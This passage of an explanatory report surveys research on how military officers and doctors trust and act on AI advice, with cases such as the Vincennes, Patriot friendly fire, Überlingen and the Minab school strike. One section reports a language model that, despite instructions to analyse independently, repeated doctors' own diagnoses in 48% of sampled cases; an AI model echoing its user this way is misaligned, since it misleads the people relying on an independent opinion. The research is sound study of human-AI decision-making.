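In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at that college and the Naval War College. Most were between 36 and 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used the conjoint method, in which people judge a series of invented profiles whose features vary at random. If high-precision profiles get better ratings on average than low-precision ones, precision is probably the reason, because the random variation evens out the other features. A researcher can therefore test many features at once on a fairly small group.

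Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology, and rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one point on the original scale equals 0.25.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
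| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Other countries using it | Allies, partners or adversaries | No clear effect |

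The ninth feature was the number of soldiers the technology saved. Trust was lowest, at 0.58, when it saved the fewest. Officers were especially wary of fully autonomous strikes. One wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system with no human to hold accountable.

The officers' trust ratings averaged roughly 0.65, on the trusting side of the neutral 0.5, although Lushenko stresses their scepticism. Trust was almost the same with international regulation (0.67), which he also emphasises, as with American regulation (0.66). The officers seem to have wanted some regulation, without clearly preferring one kind.

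The large effect of civilian deaths is harder to interpret. Lushenko defines trust in terms of how reliably a technology will perform, but each scenario included the number of civilians killed. An officer who gave a low rating after reading of 2,000 deaths may have been condemning the result rather than predicting that the system would malfunction.

The study also provides less evidence about advice to commanders than its title suggests. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario described a new military technology, not a machine that recommends a strategy. In his Modern War Institute article, he presents the same survey as evidence about trust on the battlefield. He argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests that anyone who disagrees repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

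Officers elsewhere also prefer human control. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of students on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025. The students strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks, provided that humans stayed involved in the decisions.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

A second experiment at the two colleges that October did distinguish between levels of decision. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, divided officers into five groups. Four groups each read about AI used for tactical decisions (how to fight on the battlefield) or strategic ones (how to achieve the aims of the war), with human or machine oversight. The fifth read a description without these details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their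 support for it.

Trust was lowest for strategic AI under machine oversight, 18.8% below the fifth group's average. Trust in strategic AI under human oversight, which most closely matches a system that advises a staff, was 10.5% below that average. Both differences were significant, but a further analysis confirmed only the larger one.

Of the four kinds of AI, officers' support, unlike their trust, was highest for tactical AI under machine oversight. They supported this kind significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a trust paradox and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept ways of fighting that go against their own preferences. In the US Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko blames this pressure on a belief among military leaders that AI will transform war and that the United States needs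 it to stay ahead of its adversaries.

That explanation is plausible, but there are others. An officer might expect a system to fail one time in ten and still want it, believing that slower human decisions would lead to more deaths. This is no more contradictory than following a bank adviser one doesn't fully trust. Whatever the reason, commanders who support buying a system may not act on its recommendations.

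### Cadets and colonels

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American university students to become officers. According to his Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

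This fits researchers' common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars, as noted in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow. But cadets differ from colonels in age, education, combat experience and responsibility, and the two surveys can't separate the effects of these differences. Among the senior officers, those with more education trusted AI less.

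The surveys also don't show which group would use AI better, because they didn't give respondents right or wrong advice. In the podcast, Sparrow says that people who grow up with a technology may understand it well enough to see that old fears were silly, or may grow so used to it that they stop noticing its problems. A trusting attitude doesn't necessarily lead to gullible behaviour, as the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

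The attitudes of older officers may matter more because they hold more power. In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) point out that armed forces promote almost entirely from within, so any resistance to AI may come from the people in charge. Balis and O'Neill also warn against overstating generational differences, since older officers can learn to use new technology.

### Does experience change what doctors do?

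Medical experiments provide better evidence on the effects of experience, because researchers know which advice was right and can see how doctors responded to it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions in 24 photographs were benign or malignant. The dermatologists answered on a scale from 0 to 100, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its verdicts were wrong.

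In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. In the 569 cases where the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer 86% of the time. The dermatologists mostly kept their first answer whether or not it was right, so the 86% is not evidence of good judgement. The two rates add up to 96%, slightly below the 100% expected from choosing between the two answers by coin toss.

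The scoring may have contributed to this. Answers between 41 and 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 65 to 55 on a malignant lesion went from right to wrong while still leaning towards malignant. One who started at 35 had to reach 61 to be marked right. Measured by weight on advice, the dermatologists did move slightly further towards right advice than wrong advice.

The dermatologists still gained very little from good AI advice. When only the dermatologist or only the AI was right, the AI was right 71% of the time. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, but it would have reached 79% if they had adopted every AI verdict.

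Experience made little difference to how dermatologists used the AI's advice. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less, which reduced their weight on advice by about 0.001 for each year of practice, or 0.02 over 20 years. Dermatologists who trusted the AI less were better at resisting its wrong advice but worse at accepting its right advice, so any benefit of experience also had a drawback. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among those with up to five years' experience and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more. The gains did not differ significantly.

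Experts who are more accurate than juniors should follow a machine less often. Suppose a program is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the doctors'. When they disagree, the program is about twice as likely to be right as a junior who is right 65% of the time, but only about half as likely as a consultant who is right 90% of the time. But the established dermatologists were hardly more accurate than their juniors, so their extra years of experience did not justify relying on the AI less.

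*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with other specialists. Twenty-two endoscopists, who examine the digestive tract with a camera, watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The table covers the videos they judged first without AI and then with it.

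| | 18 non-experts | 4 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 37 of 52 (71%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |

The experts seem to have benefited less from right advice without resisting wrong advice any better. They were also more confident than the others, regardless of how well they performed. But there were only four experts, and the ten-point gap in corrections could easily be due to chance. The "non-experts" were also experienced, with an average of ten years in practice, compared with 15 for the experts.

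Roser and colleagues also report that, when the AI was right, experts' changes of answer were significantly more likely than non-experts' to go from right to wrong. They suggest algorithm aversion as a possible reason. But the result comes from only five of the experts' 21 changes and six of the non-experts' 76. Aversion is also an odd explanation, since the AI had supported the experts' first answer. The experts may just have changed their minds after seeing the video again.

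Many of the endoscopists saw AI as a tool for less experienced colleagues. Of the 16 who completed a survey, 14 recommended it for inexperienced examiners and nine for experts in Barrett's esophagus.

Other research is divided. Nagendran and colleagues found no link between intensive care doctors' experience and how far they followed AI suggestions. But Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite evidence that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, while novices are more likely to follow wrong advice. They argue that the main cause is how competent people feel, which may not match how competent they are.

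Wolczynski and colleagues ran an experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. When the AI advised on every decision, participants who considered themselves experts accepted less and less of the advice, although all of it was appropriate. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so they weren't reacting to proven mistakes. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with the participants' own judgement.

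If trust depends more on how competent people feel than on how competent they are, rank could affect trust even when it brings no relevant expertise. A general usually knows less about radar signals than a radar analyst does, but may be more used to being right. None of these experiments tested the effect of rank, because they involved doctors or consumers who decided for themselves.

### How the staff can change the advice

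A commander who never sees the machine's output has to trust the people who report it. Balis and O'Neill discuss this problem in a paper based on existing research and on interviews with experts and users in defence, universities and industry. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the paper with the defence company QinetiQ.

They argue that people must trust five things: the decision to use AI for a particular purpose, the data, the way the system processes the data, its output, and the organisation around it. In their view, the levels of trust multiply, so someone with no trust in the data has no trust overall. This is a conceptual model, and they did not measure trust in any of the five.

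They report that British military users of decision-support systems often know the developers, and that their trust in those people carries over to the software. They also heard from a retired French colonel that parachute regiments lost confidence when machines began packing their parachutes, and regained it after the army made the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random. A staff officer might have this kind of reassurance about a system, but a general several levels higher has to rely on the staff officer's word.

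Senior commanders also have fewer chances to learn from results. Balis and O'Neill note that military decisions take time to show their effects, particularly for commanders higher in the chain, and that other events make those effects hard to trace. A general may never learn whether rejecting a system's plan prolonged a campaign, while an analyst may learn the same day whether a convoy arrived where the system predicted.

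The staff have to condense what they know into a short briefing, which may not include the machine's full recommendation. Suppose three officers, each right 65% of the time, expect an attack from the north, while a system that is right 80% of the time predicts one from the south. If both directions were equally likely beforehand and all four err independently, the officers are about 62% likely to be right. But if the briefing leaves out the system's prediction, the commander has reason to think they are 86% likely to be right.

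A warning can also weaken even when everyone passes it on. Suppose a system estimates a 90% chance of an attack, and three officers in turn report the figure upwards. If each has doubts and moves it halfway towards 50%, it falls to 70%, then 60%, and the commander hears 55%.

When the staff agree with the machine, the commander may count the machine's answer more than once. Suppose that answer is 80% likely to be right and two of the officers simply adopt it. A commander who takes them for independent sources will think the answer is 93% likely to be right.

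These numbers are invented, so they show how much distortion is possible but not how often it happens. Balis and O'Neill offer some testimony that it happens with human intelligence, writing that it is "not unknown" for commanders to demand new intelligence when the first reports contradict what they already believe. Staff who know a commander's preferences might drop a machine's objection without being asked.

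Fear of blame could make staff either more or less likely to report a machine's dissent. Lushenko suggests that political and military leaders could lose their positions if a war based on a machine's advice failed. A written warning that a commander overruled could be just as damaging, as it was for the imaginary radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had flagged. Loyal staff might therefore keep a machine's dissent out of the briefing, while staff who fear blame themselves might make sure it is on record. Neither Lushenko nor Balis and O'Neill measured how staffs behave.

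### Thousands of plans, one briefing

Planning software can produce far more options than a commander has time to consider, so some filtering is unavoidable. The US Air Force has tested such software in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which military operators and software developers work together on simulated battle problems. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* dates the first trial to April 2025.

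In the second trial, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams (Henley, 2025, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*). *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour and ranked each by how well it suited the situation and the commander's intent.

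With about 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them all. If the commander wants to choose between three, someone has to discard 99% of them. Staff who read only the top of the list leave most of the filtering to the machine. If they instead search the list for a plan they already favour, they will probably find one, and can then tell the commander that the machine recommended it too.

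The third trial compared the quality of machine and human plans. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* reports that machines produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. These figures compare the best machine with typical human performance, so the average machine's lead was probably smaller. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* adds that the systems in the trials could still propose bad or nonsensical options, which people had to catch.

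The operators seem to have been enthusiastic about the tools. In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, recalls them saying they would "love to have them tomorrow". This is evidence of support but not necessarily of trust, since Lushenko's officers also supported systems they didn't trust.

ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later trial that put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and collected data on workload. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, reports that early results from a May 2026 follow-up again pointed to faster decisions.

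These results cover the speed, number and quality of plans and the operators' workload. They don't show which plans a staff would pass on, what would happen to a plan that contradicted the staff's own view, or whether a commander would make better decisions as a result. To find out, researchers could compare the machine's full output with the briefing the staff prepared from it, then ask the commander what the machine had recommended.

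## What happened in real cases where people and machines disagreed?

Accident inquiries describe cases where people and machines disagreed and the stakes were ones no experiment can reproduce. The machine was right in some cases and wrong in others, and not everyone followed it. In the most urgent cases, people had less than a minute to decide. Several cases are less clear-cut than popular retellings suggest.

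### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them. People often cite the case as an example of operators ignoring a machine that was right. The Navy's inquiry mostly supports this account, with some complications.

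The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar data with signals from aircraft transponders, the radio devices that identify a plane. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the system's tapes recorded a steady climb and the transponder code the airport had assigned to the flight. Several crew members remembered the plane flying much lower. Each row of the table gives one person's recollection.

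| Moment | Altitude recalled | Altitude on the tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles from the ship | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles from the ship | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |
| When the first missile hit | 7,000 feet | 13,500 feet |

A petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on the reports without checking the true altitude, which his own console could show. He later said the data had meant nothing to him because he "reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable. Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached this conclusion independently, in which case their agreement added little evidence.

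Captain Will Rogers had the authority to fire, and his superior had agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first. Rogers had known about the aircraft for roughly four minutes and had less than a minute for the final decision. He was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. The large screens in front of him labeled the aircraft "F-14" but couldn't display its altitude. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the label was the opinion of the crew member who had attached it.

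The crew overlooked correct machine readings, but they also accepted a misleading one. A separate device for querying transponders briefly picked up a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had set the device to the area around the airport, which the military also used, and had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner, so the signal may have come from a military plane on the ground.

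A later account suggests that a change of track number also caused confusion. The airliner was first numbered 4474, which the computers then changed to 4131. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* says that Rogers asked about 4474 after the system had given that number to a US Navy jet, and was correctly told that 4474 was descending. The Navy's timeline partly supports this. It records that an operator selected 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the missiles hit, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Some crew members remembered a speed of 445 or 450 knots, but Flight 655 was flying at about 380. The altitudes fit less well, since the distant aircraft was then at 11,900 feet. If the account is right, the crew asked the system about the wrong aircraft rather than rejecting its answer.

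The inquiry favoured a psychological explanation. A medical team suggested that the petty officer, already convinced that an F-14 was attacking, may have misperceived data that didn't fit. The U.S. Department of Defense report also records disagreement about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings.

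The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the same aircraft harmless. This suggests the data could support a better decision. But the aircraft was not heading for his ship, and he was not in a gun battle.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the system's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The U.S. Army (2004) identified the plane as an F-16 and said nobody on the ground was hurt.

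The Patriot cases are the clearest examples of people following wrong machine output, or failing to stop a system that acted on it. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, as saying that some of the incoming missiles on its operators' screens did not exist and that others were friendly aircraft. Britain's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the plane had appeared to the Patriot crew as a missile heading straight for them, and that they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

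The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its classified report on the Patriot missile system. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with information from other sensors, without which crews had little basis for contradicting the system.

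Training made this worse. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had weakened. More authority to overrule the machine might not have helped these officers much without better information and more practice.

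Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as "puzzled" that the identification problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The operators' trust was therefore only part of the failure, since the people responsible for the system had known about the problem and left it in place.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The error is usually attributed to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

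Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground-based radar had not confirmed the launches. The first reason resembles Meehl's broken leg, because it was a relevant fact the satellite system did not use. It also reflects how unlikely a five-missile attack was. Suppose the system raises a false alarm of this kind once in 1,000 days, and the chance of a real five-missile attack on any day is one in a million. Even if the system never misses an attack, an alarm is then about 1,000 times more likely to be false than real.

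The account rests largely on testimony from Petrov and other officers that became public only in the 1990s. Petrov's reasons may be clearer in hindsight than they were that night. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", which sounds more like a hunch than a calculation. He had no authority to launch missiles. His job was to assess the warning and report it, so we can't know whether a different report would have led to war.

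### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. The Tupolev's crew had received opposite instructions from a machine and a person.

The machine was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It uses signals from other aircraft's transponders to predict their paths, independently of controllers on the ground. At the height of these two planes, it issues a traffic advisory, a warning to look out for the other aircraft, about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken command such as "climb, climb". When both planes have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears a command to climb and the other to descend.

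The person was an air traffic controller in Zurich. The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident bureau. Both planes were flying at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller starts to order a descent to 35,000 feet | |
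| 36 | TCAS command to climb, just as the crew begin to descend | TCAS command to descend, which the pilot follows |
| 33 | Copilot: "It says climb." Captain: "He is guiding us down." | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS command to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS command to climb faster; copilot again objects | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

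The controller did not know about the TCAS commands. He was working alone at two desks while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Because of maintenance that night, he had no visual warning of conflicts, and his direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres were not working. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone. The Zurich controller ordered the Tupolev to descend at least a minute too late to keep the required distance between the planes. Once he saw it descending, he turned to another aircraft, and he did not hear the Boeing crew's report.

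The Tupolev's captain had several reasons to believe the controller. Controllers' instructions were normally binding, and this one was urgent and came before the TCAS command. The controller then repeated it and correctly gave the other plane's last assigned altitude, though he said the plane was on the wrong side of the Tupolev. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. Unlike the Boeing's pilots, they had also never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

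Rank may have mattered too. The captain was an instructor and the airline's chief pilot, while the copilot who spoke up for the machine sat behind the others and had no official duties on the flight. The captain answered the copilot's first objection by referring to the controller, and nobody answered the second. The copilot was right about the machine, but the BFU judged his remarks too unassertive to make the captain reconsider.

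Knowing which adviser was usually more accurate would not have been enough to resolve this conflict, because the safety of each order depended on what the other crew did. The controller's order to descend would have taken the Tupolev about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. But the order was dangerous because the Boeing's crew were following TCAS and descending too. Their descent would have helped to separate the planes if the Tupolev had climbed. The TCAS command to climb was a clue, since it normally meant that the other crew had a command to descend, but the captain may not have known that.

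TCAS also worked less well once one crew did not follow its command. The Boeing's crew died even though they followed the correct procedure. When their pilot followed the command to descend faster, the difference in altitude between the planes shrank. The system could reverse its commands, but the conditions for a reversal were never met. One condition was that the planes be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction, and they were descending almost together.

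### The rules before and after

The BFU named the Tupolev's manoeuvre against the TCAS command as one of the immediate causes, but it also blamed incomplete and contradictory rules. A pilot who knew all the relevant documents could have found support for either following the command or going against it.

- The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, said that TCAS was there to assist pilots, who kept "full authority" to choose how to avoid a collision.
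- Another ICAO document said that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command, but this warning appeared in an annex consisting mainly of technical specifications.
- The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. It also told pilots to follow a TCAS command that was inconsistent with a controller's clearance, unless they invoked emergency authority.
- The Tupolev's flight manual treated lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important protection against collisions. Elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS command.

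European guidance did address the conflict directly and told pilots to follow TCAS, but it had no legal force for either airline.

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS commands even if a controller gave a contrary instruction before, during or after them. ICAO's procedures now require this, unless following the command would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot has reported a TCAS manoeuvre. This rule already existed in 2002, but it could not help at Überlingen because the controller never heard the report.

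The precedence rule makes sense even if TCAS is sometimes wrong, because it gives each crew a good reason to expect the other to follow its own TCAS command. The commands keep planes apart reliably only if both crews follow them. The case for such a rule is weaker when one doctor or analyst decides alone, because nobody else's safety depends on predicting which adviser they will follow.

### The school in Minab

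On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and AI's role is still disputed.

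The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images suggest that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting staff used images about seven years old, which did not show the school.

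The military entered the site into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

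Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company had since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This doesn't show that Maven malfunctioned in February, since software can work as designed and still lack a check its users expect. The two accounts are compatible, because the staff may have trusted Maven to do something Palantir had never promised.

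The officials also described failures that had little to do with trust in software. The order to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left little time for checks. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the target, so it is also unclear how much difference more scepticism about Maven would have made.

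Minab is also an imperfect example of a conflict between people and a machine. There is no report that anyone argued against the strike and was overruled in favor of Maven's recommendation. The person who had noticed the changes and the people who approved the target were using separate systems, so the disagreement never came into the open.

Much of this comes from anonymous officials, who may have reasons to spread the blame, and Palantir has an interest in denying it. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In March, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to share the truth once the military had found it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence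 review into Iran school strike* later relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. When Bloomberg's investigation appeared in September, the Pentagon had still not released its report, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months.

### Conflicts that nobody investigates

Investigators usually study a decision because something went wrong, so their files are a poor guide to how often people trust machines too much or too little. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conflicts, the machine is right 8,000 times, and people follow it 90% of the time whether it is right or not.

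| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People follow it** | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| **People reject it** | 800 | 200 |

If every wrong decision leads to an inquiry and no right one does, there will be 2,600 inquiries, and in 69% of them people will have followed a wrong machine. If people always overruled the machine, they would make 8,000 mistakes instead of 2,600, but someone who read only the inquiry files might conclude that people should overrule it more often.

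The Patriot shootdowns are unusual because they can be compared with a known total number of engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly-fire incidents at 18% of the system's engagements in the invasion. This fits the two aircraft shot down and the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots appear to have destroyed, since 2 ÷ 11 is about 18%. The figure leaves out the times when a crew saw a false target and rightly held fire, so it can't show how often operators followed wrong output.

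Successful decisions sometimes become famous, as Petrov's did, but usually because the danger was extraordinary and someone talked about it. When a pilot follows a correct TCAS command and lands safely, investigators have little to explain. The Tupolev's TCAS computer had also stored a traffic advisory from its departure from Moscow that evening, which had led to nothing. Investigators found the record only because they were studying the collision.

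## What helps people weigh conflicting recommendations?

Anything that makes people warier of a machine tends to make them follow its wrong advice less often, but it may also make them reject more of its right advice. A remedy is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm from one error than it adds from the other. Whether it does depends partly on how often the machine is right, so a remedy that helps people using a mediocre system can hurt those using a good one.

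### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

People usually decide better with a machine's advice than without it, but worse than the more accurate of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below). The second comparison slightly understates how well people and AI did together, because whichever side scored higher alone may have done so partly by luck.

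The average conceals opposite results. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the better one. Where the AI alone beat people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
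|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, advice improves decisions least, relative to what the machine could achieve alone, where people most need help.

Experiments on newer AI show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments on generative AI, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

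### Answering before seeing the advice

Writing down their own answer first keeps people from simply adopting the machine's, but it doesn't necessarily make their final decisions more accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a language model set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

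The model alone scored slightly higher than either group. This may explain why seeing its answer early did no harm, since being drawn towards an adviser's answer is harmful only when the adviser is wrong.

The doctors' answers also influenced the model's. Doctors who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the model along with the case. Although it was instructed to analyse the case independently, its output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it was given only the case. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should therefore give the model the case without her own answer.

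### Showing advice only on request or in a conflict

A system can also withhold its advice until the person asks for it or gives an answer that differs from the system's. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements on people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically on half the pairs and had to request it on the rest. They requested it only 26.5% of the time, and their overall accuracy did not change. When they had to ask, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right and somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, though the improvement was not significant. People asked when they were unsure and then tended to accept the answer.

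In a later experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. The table shows their errors as a share of all pairs, alongside those they made when the verdict was always visible.

| Error | Verdict always visible | Verdict shown only in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with a right verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Followed a wrong verdict after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
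| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no verdict | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Both kinds of error fell when people saw the advice only when there was a conflict. The published percentages imply a switch rate of about 59% and a hold rate of 84%. These add up to 143%, well above the 100% expected from tossing a coin, so these people could often tell which side was right. Being able to look at the faces again probably helped.

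But the overall gain was not statistically significant, and the third row shows why it was small. People also made about a quarter of the AI's mistakes, and the arrangement gave them no reason to recheck those pairs. They may even have taken the lack of a warning as confirmation.

### Making people stop and think

Designers can also force people to think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. Some immediately saw a simulated AI's advice with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The AI was right 75% of the time, and the analysis covered 199 people.

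| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
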